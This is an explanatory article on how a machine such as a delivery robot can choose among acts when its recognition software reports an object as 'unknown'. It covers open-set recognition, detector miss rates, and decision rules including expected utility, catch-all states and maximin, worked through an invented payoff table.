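# How an agent should act on something it cannot identify: expected utility, maximin, minimax regret and info-gap rules

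## What is the choice facing an agent that cannot identify what it perceives?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose among acts when it does not know what each act will lead to. In most textbook problems, the agent has a list of the ways the world might be and is unsure only which is the real one. Machines that move around streets and warehouses face an awkward variant of this problem. Their sensors and recognition software produce a percept, a report of what surrounds the machine at one moment. Occasionally the report is just "unknown" because the thing ahead fits none of the software's categories. The machine must act anyway, because standing still is also an act and has its own drawbacks.

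A small delivery robot on a pavement detects a low, dark shape across its path, and its software returns "unknown". The shape may be a crumpled bag that the wheels would flatten harmlessly, debris that would bend an axle, or an animal. The robot can continue at its normal speed, creep past, or stop. Choosing among these acts is a problem for decision theory, but the right choice also depends on how the software arrived at "unknown" and how reliable that label is.

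### How a machine comes to report "unknown"

A classifier is software that sorts inputs, here images, into categories. Its designers fix the list of categories, collect example images for each, and adjust the software until it labels the examples correctly. Closed-set recognition rests on the assumption that everything the classifier meets later also belongs somewhere on the list. The usual last step of the computation builds that assumption in. The network computes a score z for each of its N categories, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

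p(category k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_N))

These probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for things outside the list. Suppose the robot's classifier has classes only for pedestrians, bicycles and bins. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 would mean that the image looks like none of them, but they give the same percentages because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

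Rejecting any answer below some minimum probability catches some strange inputs but not all. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) shows a picture of rocks that a network labels "baseball" with a probability of only 0.15, which a threshold would reject. It also shows an artificial image that looks nothing like a baseball to a human but gets the same label with a probability of 1.0. Adding an "other" category filled with assorted pictures does not solve the problem either, because nobody can collect examples of everything.

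In open-set recognition, things from outside the training categories may turn up, and "unknown" is always a permissible answer. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, formally defined it for the first time in 2013. The paper gives the example of a classifier that learns a boundary separating dogs from birds and frogs. Everything on the dog side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any actual dog picture, so a raccoon does too. To limit such errors, the paper defines open space as the region far from all the training examples, and open space risk as the share of the "dog" territory that falls inside that region. Training then has to keep down both this share and the ordinary errors on the examples.

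Bendale and Boult applied the idea to neural networks with a method they named OpenMax. For each category, it averages the pre-softmax score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a statistical curve to the distances of the images farthest from that average. When a new image arrives, the curve gives the probability that the image is an outlier for the category it seems to belong to. OpenMax lowers that category's score accordingly and assigns the difference to "unknown".

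Much later work is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how typical each input is of the training data and flags the input as unknown when the score falls below a threshold. Many researchers use the term interchangeably with open-set recognition, though it can be broader. For example, a familiar street photographed at night may also count as out of distribution if the training images all show daylight. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed definition.

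Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, compare an image with names supplied by the user, so nobody has to settle the categories before training. But as Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), the list is still finite, and the model picks the best match on it. They gave six such classifiers 50,000 images twice, once with the right name on the list and once without it. At a confidence threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half the answers that passed were wrong names for things missing from the list. Longer lists did not fix this, and as names were added, accuracy fell on images whose right name was listed.

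### Misses and false alarms

The flag can fail in either direction. A miss is a new thing that gets a familiar label, as when a tortoise comes out as a bin. A false alarm is a familiar thing that sets off the flag, such as a bin lying on its side. The threshold ties the two together: a designer who sets it to flag readily gets few misses and many false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it, and researchers commonly fix false alarms at 5% and count the misses there. (The literature's own vocabulary is treacherous. Image benchmarks tend to call a miss a "false positive", since "positive" there means "familiar", while *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a system for recognising human activities, applies the same phrase to a familiar input that triggers the flag.)

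Current detectors often fail to recognise that a picture belongs to none of the categories they know. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests them on mislabelled pictures from ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The team verified 655 pictures that belong to none of the thousand. They cover 522 kinds of thing, including a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector built on an ordinary classifier missed 64.4% of these pictures, and the best system of any type missed about 51%.

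That test is hard by design, because each picture had already fooled a human labeller. On fourteen older test sets, the same team found miss rates from 1.2% to 48.2% for one strong classifier, even after choosing the best detector for each set. *TriScore* (2026) reports average miss rates between 48% and 50% for several good detectors on four small, classic open-set tests. So the miss rate may be negligible or above one half, depending mostly on how closely the new thing resembles a familiar one, and a robot's designer seldom knows in advance which to expect.

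When new objects are rare, most flags will be false alarms, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose that one object in a hundred on the robot's route is new, and that the robot uses the better of the two systems above, which misses 51% of new objects and flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are new, and the system flags 49 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar objects, so only about 9% of the 544 flags point to something new. This proportion changes with the numbers assumed.

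A robot may also fail to flag an unknown object. It has to find an object in the scene before it can label it, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, counts unknown objects that the detector overlooks separately from those it misnames. No rule for acting on "unknown" can help in either case, because the robot carries on as if nothing unusual were there.

### What the flag leaves out

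The flag means that the software found the input odd or hard to label, not necessarily that the input is a new kind of thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the standard detectors do not measure newness. Some measure how far the image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to give. A network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks had no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may label a dog a truck with full confidence. When the team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ambiguous picture of a familiar thing can also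 leave the classifier unsure and set off a detector that relies on uncertainty. The team concludes that the whole approach is misconceived, which is a stronger claim than a robot designer needs.

Some systems also show where the unfamiliar thing is. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods on synthetic road scenes. They mark the pixels where something unfamiliar appears, without any assumption about what it is. A robot with this information can at least steer around the spot or slow down before it.

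But knowing where the thing is does not settle what to do about it. The flag comes without payoffs (numbers for how good or bad each act would turn out), a list of what the thing could be, or probabilities over that list. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, a paper on robots that read industrial gauges, says that detection alone "does not provide informative actions to take upon detection". Engineers have to supply the actions. For example, *InFeR* (2025), a navigation system, lets the robot backtrack, turn left or turn right, and has it call for human help after a set number of failed tries. The sensible response might be quite different on an industrial sorting line, and *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) leaves it to the application whether the machine should enter a failure state, ask a person or merely withhold a label.

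Sinha and colleagues argue that in robotics, a strange input matters for its effect on the decisions that follow. A delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian may cause a disaster, while the same kind of error about a distant tree may change nothing. An agent needs a description of its decision to tell these cases apart, and the percept does not contain one.

### Risk, ignorance and unawareness

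Decision theorists describe a decision with acts, states and outcomes. A state is one of the ways the world might be, such as "the object is an animal". The act and the state together determine the outcome. How hard the choice is depends on what the agent knows about the states. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson distinguishes three situations, partly following the economist Frank Knight.

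Under risk, the agent knows the probabilities of the states, or can reasonably act as if it did. For example, a European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on number 5 wins with probability 1/37. The robot would face risk if its operator had checked thousands of earlier unknown flags on similar streets and found that 96% came from harmless objects, 2% from debris and 2% from animals.

Under ignorance, the agent can list the states but has no probabilities for them. Stefánsson's example is a bet on a football match whose result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. That possibility is easy to name, but nobody can say with much authority how likely it is today. Economists following Knight call this "uncertainty", and others call it "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty". "Ignorance" is clearer because it doesn't also mean doubt in general. A robot on its first morning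 in a new city is in roughly this position. It knows that the shape may be a bag, some debris or an animal, but the old records may not show how likely each one is there.

Unawareness goes further, because some states are missing from the agent's model. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not, but never thinks of a third in which the moth becomes a pest and eats the native plants. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at that moment, without further evidence or reflection. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility through absent-mindedness as well as through lacking a concept.

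Being unaware of a state is different from thinking it impossible. An overconfident robot that gives "animal" a probability of zero has the wrong probability, but it still has the state in its model. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) explains that an event of which the agent is unaware is not even "present to mind".

Capable modern systems can have this problem too. *LEAF* (2026) describes a robot controlled by Anthropic's large model Claude Opus 5.5 as it sorts coloured cubes into boxes, one of which was covered by a nearly invisible lid. On the first attempt, the robot placed the cubes blindly and the model reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the job was done. On a second attempt, with a record of the first, the model detected the odd contact, attributed it to the wrong cause and adjusted its coordinates. It could have kept adjusting them for a long time, because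 a lid was not among the possibilities it was considering.

At the level of the classifier's categories, an "unknown" flag looks like unawareness, since the right name is not on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their models extra names to match pictures against, so that a picture resembling one of these names more than any familiar category would raise the flag. Their best model missed 51% of the new objects when given about 19,600 names from a language model, compared with 6% when given the 522 correct names. The model's representation of the objects was good enough, but it lacked the right names.

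A robot often doesn't need to know that the shape is a tortoise, only what would happen if it drove on, so a designer can group objects by that outcome. "Harmless", "debris" and "animal" are coarse states of this kind. They cover thousands of objects that no classifier has a name for, and they turn much of the robot's unawareness into ignorance of which state holds. Some unawareness remains, because the shape might be an open drain or a patch of wet cement, which fit none of these states. The designer could add a column for "none of the above", but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can form any definite idea of all the other ways the world might be. More immediately, the designer has no obvious number to write in that column's cells.

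### The delivery robot's table

With three acts and three states, the robot's decision fits into a small table. Each cell holds a payoff.

| Act | Harmless | Debris | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 30 | −30 | −100 |
| Creep past | 24 | 6 | −20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented. Stop scores 0 whatever the object is, because the robot halts before touching it and the parcel stays on board. Continue scores 30 if the object is harmless, because the parcel arrives on time. If the object is debris, Continue scores −30, because a wheel is damaged and the parcel does not arrive. If the object is an animal, Continue means driving at it at normal speed and scores −100, the lowest value in the table.

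If the object is harmless, creeping past it has a payoff of 24 instead of 30 because the delivery is late. If it is debris, the robot still gets through, but the delay and a few scrapes reduce the payoff to 6. If it is an animal, the slow approach gives it time to move and makes any contact gentle, but it might still be frightened or injured, so the payoff is −20.

These are payoffs on a utility scale, so the gaps between them reflect preferences. A designer who writes 30 and −30 on either side of zero treats a coin toss between an on-time delivery and a broken wheel as exactly as good as stopping. Similarly, the −100 makes stopping exactly as good as a gamble with 10 chances in 13 of a prompt delivery and 3 in 13 of driving at an animal. Many people would find that too lenient and write −1,000. Decision theory can't settle this disagreement because it takes the decision maker's preferences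 as given, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) note in their summary of the field in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

At this stage, the theory does offer a way to discard bad acts, and almost nobody disputes it: reject any act that another dominates. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the robot could also reverse into a hedge, for a payoff of −5 whatever the object is. Stop would dominate reversing, so the robot could rule out reversing without knowing any probabilities.

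Dominance rules out none of the acts in the robot's table. Continue scores higher than Creep past (30 to 24) and Stop if the object is harmless, but lower than both if it is debris or an animal. Creep past beats Stop if the object is harmless or debris, but loses by 20 points if it is an animal. No act is best in every state, since Continue is best for a harmless object, Creep past for debris and Stop for an animal. The statistician Thomas Ferguson, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, considered this normal, writing that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

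Dominance reasoning can mislead when the list of states is incomplete. If a designer never thought of animals and left out the animal column, Creep past would beat Stop by 24 to 0 and by 6 to 0 in the remaining columns. Stop would then be dominated, and a robot that rejects dominated acts would never stop for an unknown object. Dominitz and Manski warn that a set of states smaller than the realistic one makes some acts look dominated when they are not. Unawareness can therefore cause an error before the agent applies any rule for weighing the remaining acts.

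### Four rules for choosing

After ruling out dominated acts, the agent needs another rule to choose among those that remain, and Dominitz and Manski stress that none has a claim to be the single right one. The four serious candidates are expected utility, maximin, minimax regret and info-gap. In the robot's table, the first three each pick a different act when expected utility is calculated with the probabilities above (96%, 2% and 2%).

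- Expected utility multiplies each of an act's payoffs by the probability of its state, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.
- Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, picks the act whose worst payoff is highest.
- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic, measures in each state the gap between an act's payoff and the best payoff available there, and picks the act whose largest gap is smallest.
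- Info-gap robustness starts from an estimate and a required payoff, the lowest result the decision maker will accept, and favours the act for which the estimate can be most wrong before the result might fall short.

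## Can an agent maximise expected utility over things it has no category for?

Written as a formula, the expected utility of an act is

EU(act) = p(state 1) × payoff in state 1 + … + p(state n) × payoff in state n

An agent can calculate expected utility without identifying the object if it has a list of states, a payoff for each act in each state, and a probability for each state. The delivery robot already has coarse states and a table of payoffs, so it mainly lacks the probabilities.

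### The robot's calculation

Suppose the probabilities are 0.96 for harmless, 0.02 for debris and 0.02 for an animal.

- Continue: 0.96 × 30 + 0.02 × (−30) + 0.02 × (−100) = 26.2
- Creep past: 0.96 × 24 + 0.02 × 6 + 0.02 × (−20) = 22.76
- Stop: 0

The robot should therefore continue at normal speed. Across 1,000 flags, a robot with this policy would drive at about twenty animals. A designer alarmed by that should check the payoffs before blaming the rule. If everything else stays fixed, Creep past scores higher than Continue once the payoff for driving at an animal falls below −272. At −1,000, Continue scores only 8.2.

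The best action also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of debris stays at 0.02 and the chance of an animal is a, the chance of a harmless object is 0.98 − a. Continue is then worth 28.8 − 130a and Creep past is worth 23.64 − 44a. These are equal at a = 0.06, and Creep past falls to zero, the value of Stop, at about a = 0.54. So Continue is best when a is below 0.06, Creep past is best from there to about 0.54, and Stop is best above that. The robot only needs enough information to tell which of these ranges a is in, rather than its exact value.

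### From a flag to a probability

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to use a record of what earlier flags turned out to be. If 2 of 100 flags were animals, the estimate is 2%, but the usual 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%, which is past the break-even point. If 20 of 1,000 were animals, the estimate is the same but the upper limit falls to about 3%. A thousand checked flags would therefore be enough to choose Continue over Creep past, provided that future streets are similar to those in the record.

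A designer without such a record can work from the detector's error rates and from base rates, meaning how common each kind of object is. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(animal | flag) = P(flag | animal) × P(animal) / P(flag)

The detector from the earlier calculation flags 49% of new objects and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are new, and the detector flags 544 in total. Suppose the new objects are 22 animals, 22 pieces of debris and 56 harmless things, and every familiar object flagged is harmless (a generous assumption, since a fallen bin could damage a wheel). The detector flags 49% of the 22 animals, or about 10.8, so the chance that a flagged object is an animal is 10.8/544, or 2%. The chance that it is debris is also 2%, and the chance that it is harmless is 96%.

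These invented base rates reproduce the estimate used above. Under them, most flags are false alarms, which is why the estimate is so reassuring. If the robot were certain that the object was new, the chance of an animal would be 22%, and Creep past would have an expected utility of 10.4, compared with −11.8 for Continue.

A better detector should make the robot more cautious when it sees a flag. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% and the miss rate stayed the same, there would be only 148 flags, and about 7.3% of them would come from animals. Creeping past would then have the higher expected utility, 19.5 against 16.2. A change of route can have the same effect. If 5% of the objects were new instead of 1%, a flag from the original detector would have about a 7.5% chance of coming from an animal, and the robot should again creep past. So a fixed response to "unknown" can become the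 wrong one after a software update or a move to another neighbourhood, even if the payoffs stay the same.

The least certain input is P(flag | animal). The calculation used the detector's average rate for all new objects, but detectors miss more of the new objects that resemble familiar ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that stronger image encoders can make this problem worse. If the robot's detector flagged only 10% of animals, a flag would be weaker evidence of an animal, but most animals would go unflagged. The designer has to measure this rate on animals, preferably those that live near the route.

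Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, raise a more basic doubt. To act optimally on a signal, an agent must in effect know how signals relate to states, including how often its own perception errs. They find it implausible that an agent unsure of the state would know this more complicated relationship. In one of their examples, people guess how many coins are in a jar. The standard model assumes that each person knows the average number for such jars and relies on it more as their view of the jar gets worse. It therefore implies, absurdly, that people with hardly any time to look would agree almost perfectly.

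Making the average uncertain doesn't help much, because the modeller must then supply exact numbers to describe that uncertainty. Compte and Postlewaite also point out that expected utility doesn't depend on how well founded a probability is. A 2% estimate from 1,000 checked flags and a 2% guess both give Continue a value of 26.2. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls exact predictions that rest on weak foundations "incredible certitude".

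Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. This is sometimes taken as an answer, but the theorem doesn't establish that those probabilities match what is actually in the street, so a robot may satisfy the axioms and still regularly underestimate the chance that something is an animal.

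### When a classifier should refuse to answer

The flag can come from an expected-utility calculation. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to give a label. If a correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of c, then the best guess has an expected loss of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely category. The classifier should therefore reject the input when p is at or below 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The robot's break-even points have the same property.

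Chow's rule works if the probabilities cover everything that might turn up. A classifier trained on a fixed list of categories gives probabilities that assume the object belongs to one of them. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* how badly these probabilities can mislead. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to each of three familiar categories. The classifier gives each a probability of one third whether the true chance of an unseen category is 1% or 97%, so no threshold on its confidence can separate the two cases.

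Higher confidence can even mean that an object is more likely to be new. Suppose the true chance that an object is a bin is 30%. If the classifier reports a 33% probability for "bin", the familiar categories together account for about 91% of the possibilities. If the classifier reports 90%, they account for only a third, and the object is probably something new. With the true chance of "bin" fixed, higher confidence is therefore a reason to reject. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a general version of this for one unseen category. Their result doesn't justify reversing the classifier's thresholds, because the right threshold changes from image to image and depends on probabilities that the classifier lacks.

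The repair is to put the unseen things into the calculation. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the best policy is to reject an input when

r + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g > ε₁

Here r is the expected loss from mislabelling the image if it shows a familiar object, and π is the base rate of new objects. The ratio g measures how much more likely this image is to come from a new object than from a familiar one. The losses are ε₁ for rejecting a familiar object, ε₂ for labelling a new one and ε₃ for correctly rejecting a new one. When π is zero, the middle term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

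For example, let r = 0.03, π = 0.01, ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0. Chow's rule accepts the input because r is below ε₁. Under the extended rule, an image with g = 10 scores about 0.13 and is still labelled, while one with g = 20 scores about 0.23 and is rejected. If the loss from labelling a new object were ten times as large, an image with g = 2 would be rejected.

To calculate g, the designer needs to know how images of new objects are distributed, and Narasimhan and colleagues concede that one can hardly expect to know this. The designer can instead assume a distribution. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, do this for systems that match an image or a voice to a gallery of known identities. They reserve a prior probability for identities outside the gallery and spread it evenly over the space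 of features that the network computes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input is unknown. This probability is high for an input far from every known identity, because the probability density for known identities falls with distance while the density for unknown ones stays constant.

A blurred photograph of a known person may also land far from the gallery, and the model will then be almost certain that the person is a stranger. Erlygin and colleagues handle this by penalising rejections that rest on a vague image, one that doesn't point to any particular stranger. The robot has the same problem with a muddy lens. A high probability of "new object" may be a fact about the camera, and it would be a mistake to apply the base rates for new objects to it. (Whether the robot should wipe the lens and look again depends on the value of the information.)

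Erlygin and colleagues also warn about rating a decision by how far the evidence has moved the system's beliefs from their starting point, as an earlier method partly did. A photograph that narrows thousands of people down to two moves the beliefs a long way, but choosing either person still carries a 50% chance of error. On a set of Yahoo Answers texts, the raw version of this measure ranked the wrong decision above the right one in 81% of pairs. The earlier method needed an extra trained component to correct for this, while Erlygin and colleagues score the chance of each kind of error directly.

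Declining to label the object doesn't settle what the robot should do on the pavement. Stopping resembles Chow's "reject" in that its payoff is fixed, but the robot can also creep past, and some of its possible errors are much more serious than others. A wrong guess of "harmless" is much worse if the object is an animal than if it is debris. The sensible design is to choose an act by using the probabilities with the payoff table.

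### Equal weights

A designer with no records or base rates might treat all the states as equally likely, which can seem fair. Climate scientists often do this with forecasts from several models, taking a simple average that weights each equally. Dominitz and Manski note in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) that this practice is known as "model democracy".

If each of the robot's three states has a probability of one third, Creep past has the highest expected utility. But the designer could have split "animal" into six states (cat, dog, hedgehog, tortoise, pigeon and fox) with the same payoffs in each, or "harmless" into twenty, one for each common type of litter.

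| States | Continue | Creep past | Stop | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, debris, animal | −33.3 | 3.3 | 0 | Creep past |
| "Animal" split into six | −75.0 | −11.3 | 0 | Stop |
| "Harmless" split into twenty | 21.4 | 21.2 | 0 | Continue |

The three rows have the same street and the same payoffs and differ only in the designer's categories, yet each of the robot's acts comes out best in one of them. Splitting "animal" into just "cat" and "other animal", instead of six kinds, is enough to produce the second result, where Stop is the best act. A robot that used its classifier's categories as states would have the same problem, because its choice would depend on the categories used by whoever collected the training images.

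If the probability of an animal is 2%, dividing animals into six kinds leaves their total probability at 2% and the expected utilities unchanged. Equal weighting fails because each additional kind named raises the total. Model democracy, which weights climate models equally, has the same problem because two near-copies of one model count twice. The mathematician John Milnor made immunity to this kind of duplication one of his axioms for choice under ignorance.

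A die roll divides naturally into six outcomes because the die's faces are physically alike. Bags, axle-bending debris and animals have no such symmetry, so a designer who defends three states as more natural than twenty-two is relying on a judgement about how common the things are. It would be better to write that judgement down as a probability.

### Adding a state that nobody thought of

So far the list of states has been complete. Suppose now that a robot falls into an open drain, and the designer adds "open drain" to the table. How should the old probabilities change? The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an answer in 2013 under the name reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the condition as

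π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for any two events E and F that the agent already knew about, with π₀ for the probabilities before and π₁ for those after.

If the designer gives the drain a probability of 0.05, the probabilities of the other states shrink to 0.912, 0.019 and 0.019, and a harmless object remains 48 times as likely as an animal. If the drain's payoffs are −80 for Continue, −10 for Creep past and 0 for Stop, Continue is now worth 20.9 and Creep past 21.1, so the robot should creep past. The designer had to choose the 0.05, because the rule fixes only the ratios among the old states.

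*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same condition, reverse Bayesianism, to an agent that comes across objects one at a time. For example, a robot that encounters a tortoise for the first time should not change its view of how common bins are compared with bicycles. This seems right in the tortoise case, but Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement of rationality because they think it has counterexamples.

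A counterexample is easy to construct for the robot. Suppose the people who checked the old flags tagged many smooth grey patches as harmless, and somebody later realises that a few of them were wet cement. The new state should take its probability from "harmless" and leave "animal" alone, so the ratio of "harmless" to "animal" should fall. A defender of the principle could say that awareness grew first, and that the old photographs then became evidence for something new. *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for this mixture, since an agent's final beliefs can reflect ordinary learning as well as new awareness. That may save the principle, but it also makes it less useful in practice, because an important discovery will often change how people read the old evidence.

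In any case, reverse Bayesianism applies after the discovery, but the robot needs a way to take the drain into account before anyone has thought of drains.

The usual device is a catch-all state, a "none of the above" column. Steele and Stefánsson have doubts about catch-alls but accept a modest version that stands only for whatever the agent suspects it has left out. They compare it with ordinary thinking, in which someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a flock of swooping magpies. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, goes further and argues that the standard objections to catch-alls fail, because becoming aware of something means learning to draw finer distinctions among possibilities that were there all along. The dispute matters for the theory of belief, but the modest version is enough for a robot's designer,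 who can add a state in which the object on the pavement is neither harmless, nor debris, nor an animal.

Such a column needs a probability, which the agent can estimate from past surprises, as in a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that Steele and Stefánsson describe. If 5 of the last 1,000 checked flags came from things that fitted none of the three states, 0.5% is a reasonable starting estimate.

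Hindsight makes this look easier than it is. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study by Cogley and Sargent that modelled the American central bank as averaging over three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. The study gave two of the theories a starting probability of 0.01 each, but economists had not yet developed either one in 1960. Dominitz and Manski remark that both belonged in the residual "none of the above" state at that point.

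### A payoff for "none of the above"

The payoffs of a catch-all state are harder to specify. Dominitz and Manski quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that such a state comes with "a very ill-defined consequence". If its payoffs were known, it would be an ordinary state.

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, show that the mathematics can accommodate a catch-all by setting out axioms under which an agent's choices reveal a utility even for consequences that it can't imagine and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate how this might work with a policy-maker who is deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. She would spray given any of the events on her list, but she abstains because she worries about what is not on it. Her refusal shows that, given the catch-all, she expects spraying to turn out much worse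 than abstaining.

The same inference works for the robot's designer. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05, scales down the rest, and still prefers Creep past to Continue, she must believe that creeping is better by more than 65 points on average in the catch-all state. With a probability of 0.01, the gap would have to be more than 340 points. This can expose a strange attitude towards the catch-all. But it derives the payoff from the choice, so it can't provide a reasonable attitude to a designer who has none and wants help choosing.

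Other proposals base the payoff on something familiar. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) assumes that an act does as well in an unforeseen event as in similar foreseen ones. In effect, the agent raises the probabilities of the events it knows. This makes sense if the designer can judge what the surprises will resemble, but the answer depends on that judgement. With a catch-all probability of 0.05, Continue wins 23.4 to 21.9 if surprises are like debris, but Creep past wins 20.6 to 19.9 if they are like animals.

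*Unintended Consequences* (2026) assigns a single value to all unknown outcomes and gives each act its own probability of leading to them. If that probability were the same for every act, the unknown outcomes would change every act's expected utility by the same amount and could never alter a choice. They matter for the robot only because driving fast over a strange object is more likely to lead to them than stopping is.

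Researchers also disagree on whether surprises are good or bad on average. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), which deals with agents that learn by trial and reward, assumes that an undiscovered situation is very probably worth no more than the average known one. A delivery robot on a pavement can probably assume something similar, since few unidentified objects make a delivery go better than a clear path would.

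In *Data, Cases and States*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024) give the catch-all a subjective weight and a set of possible outcomes, drawn from the agent's past experience, instead of a single value. The agent values this set as a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, and a more optimistic agent puts more weight on the best. In the robot's table, with a catch-all weight of 0.05, Continue is best if the best outcome gets more than about 17% of the weight in this average, and Creep past is best otherwise. The choice therefore depends on the agent's optimism, which at least makes the disagreement visible. A drawback is that the set contains only outcomes from past experience, so the calculation leaves out any surprise worse than those the agent has seen.

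Dominitz and Manski avoid even the measure of optimism. They give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and these weights need not add up to one. This changes little for expected utility, because dividing the weights by their total turns them back into probabilities, provided that the total is finite. Putting bounds on the payoffs in the residual state is more useful. If one act beats another everywhere within those bounds, the agent can rank it higher. Otherwise, expected utility can't decide between them.

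Continue leads Creep past by 3.44 points over the listed states. If those states keep their weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the residual state gets a weight of 0.05, Continue is certain to stay ahead only if creeping is never better by more than about 69 points in the residual state (3.44 divided by 0.05). Creeping is 80 points better than continuing when the object is an animal. If a surprise could be as bad as an animal or as benign as a paper bag, creeping's advantage could be above or below 69 points, so the robot cannot rank the two acts. With a residual weight below 0.043, Continue would again be certain to stay ahead, as long as no surprise favours creeping by more than an animal does. The log of past surprises suggests a weight of 0.005, which is well below that.

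Creep past and Stop are much easier to compare. Creep past leads by 22.76 points, so with a weight of 0.05 on the residual state, stopping would have to be at least 455 points better in that state to overturn the ranking. A designer can reasonably doubt that anything on a pavement would make creeping that bad for a small, slow robot. So the robot can rank some acts without a definite payoff for "none of the above", provided someone sets a limit on how bad a surprise could be. The policy-maker with the reflective particles has no obvious place to set that limit, because nobody has tried anything similar on that scale.

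## What happens if the agent assumes the worst?

Maximin, the rule that picks the act whose worst payoff is highest, does without probabilities. Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 for choices under ignorance. Written as a formula, the rule is:

choose the act with the largest value of min(payoff in state 1, …, payoff in state n)

Wald's model resembles a game in which the agent moves first and an opponent, having seen the move, picks the state that hurts the agent most. The opponent represents the agent's ignorance, so the agent can use the model without believing that the world is hostile.

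### The robot's worst payoffs

The delivery robot's worst payoffs are −100 for Continue, −20 for Creep past and 0 for Stop, so it stops. Stopping guarantees a payoff of at least 0, whatever the object is.

The designer also has to specify little, because maximin uses only the order of the payoffs. Under expected utility, it mattered whether driving at an animal scored −100 or −1,000, but maximin gives the same answer for both. But it also ignores the reward for a prompt delivery, whether that is 30 points or 3,000.

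If the earlier estimate of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 is right, a robot that assumes the worst and stops gives up 22.76 points per flag compared with creeping past. The detector described earlier flags 544 of every 10,000 objects, and about 11 of those are animals, so the robot would stop about fifty times for each animal.

Maximin doesn't always favour stopping. A stationary robot can block a narrow pavement and force a wheelchair user into the road. If stopping has a payoff of −25 in every state, the worst payoffs are −25 for stopping, −20 for creeping past and −100 for the remaining option, so the robot creeps past. It does so whenever the worst payoff from stopping is below −20, even if that payoff occurs in only one state, such as when the object is harmless.

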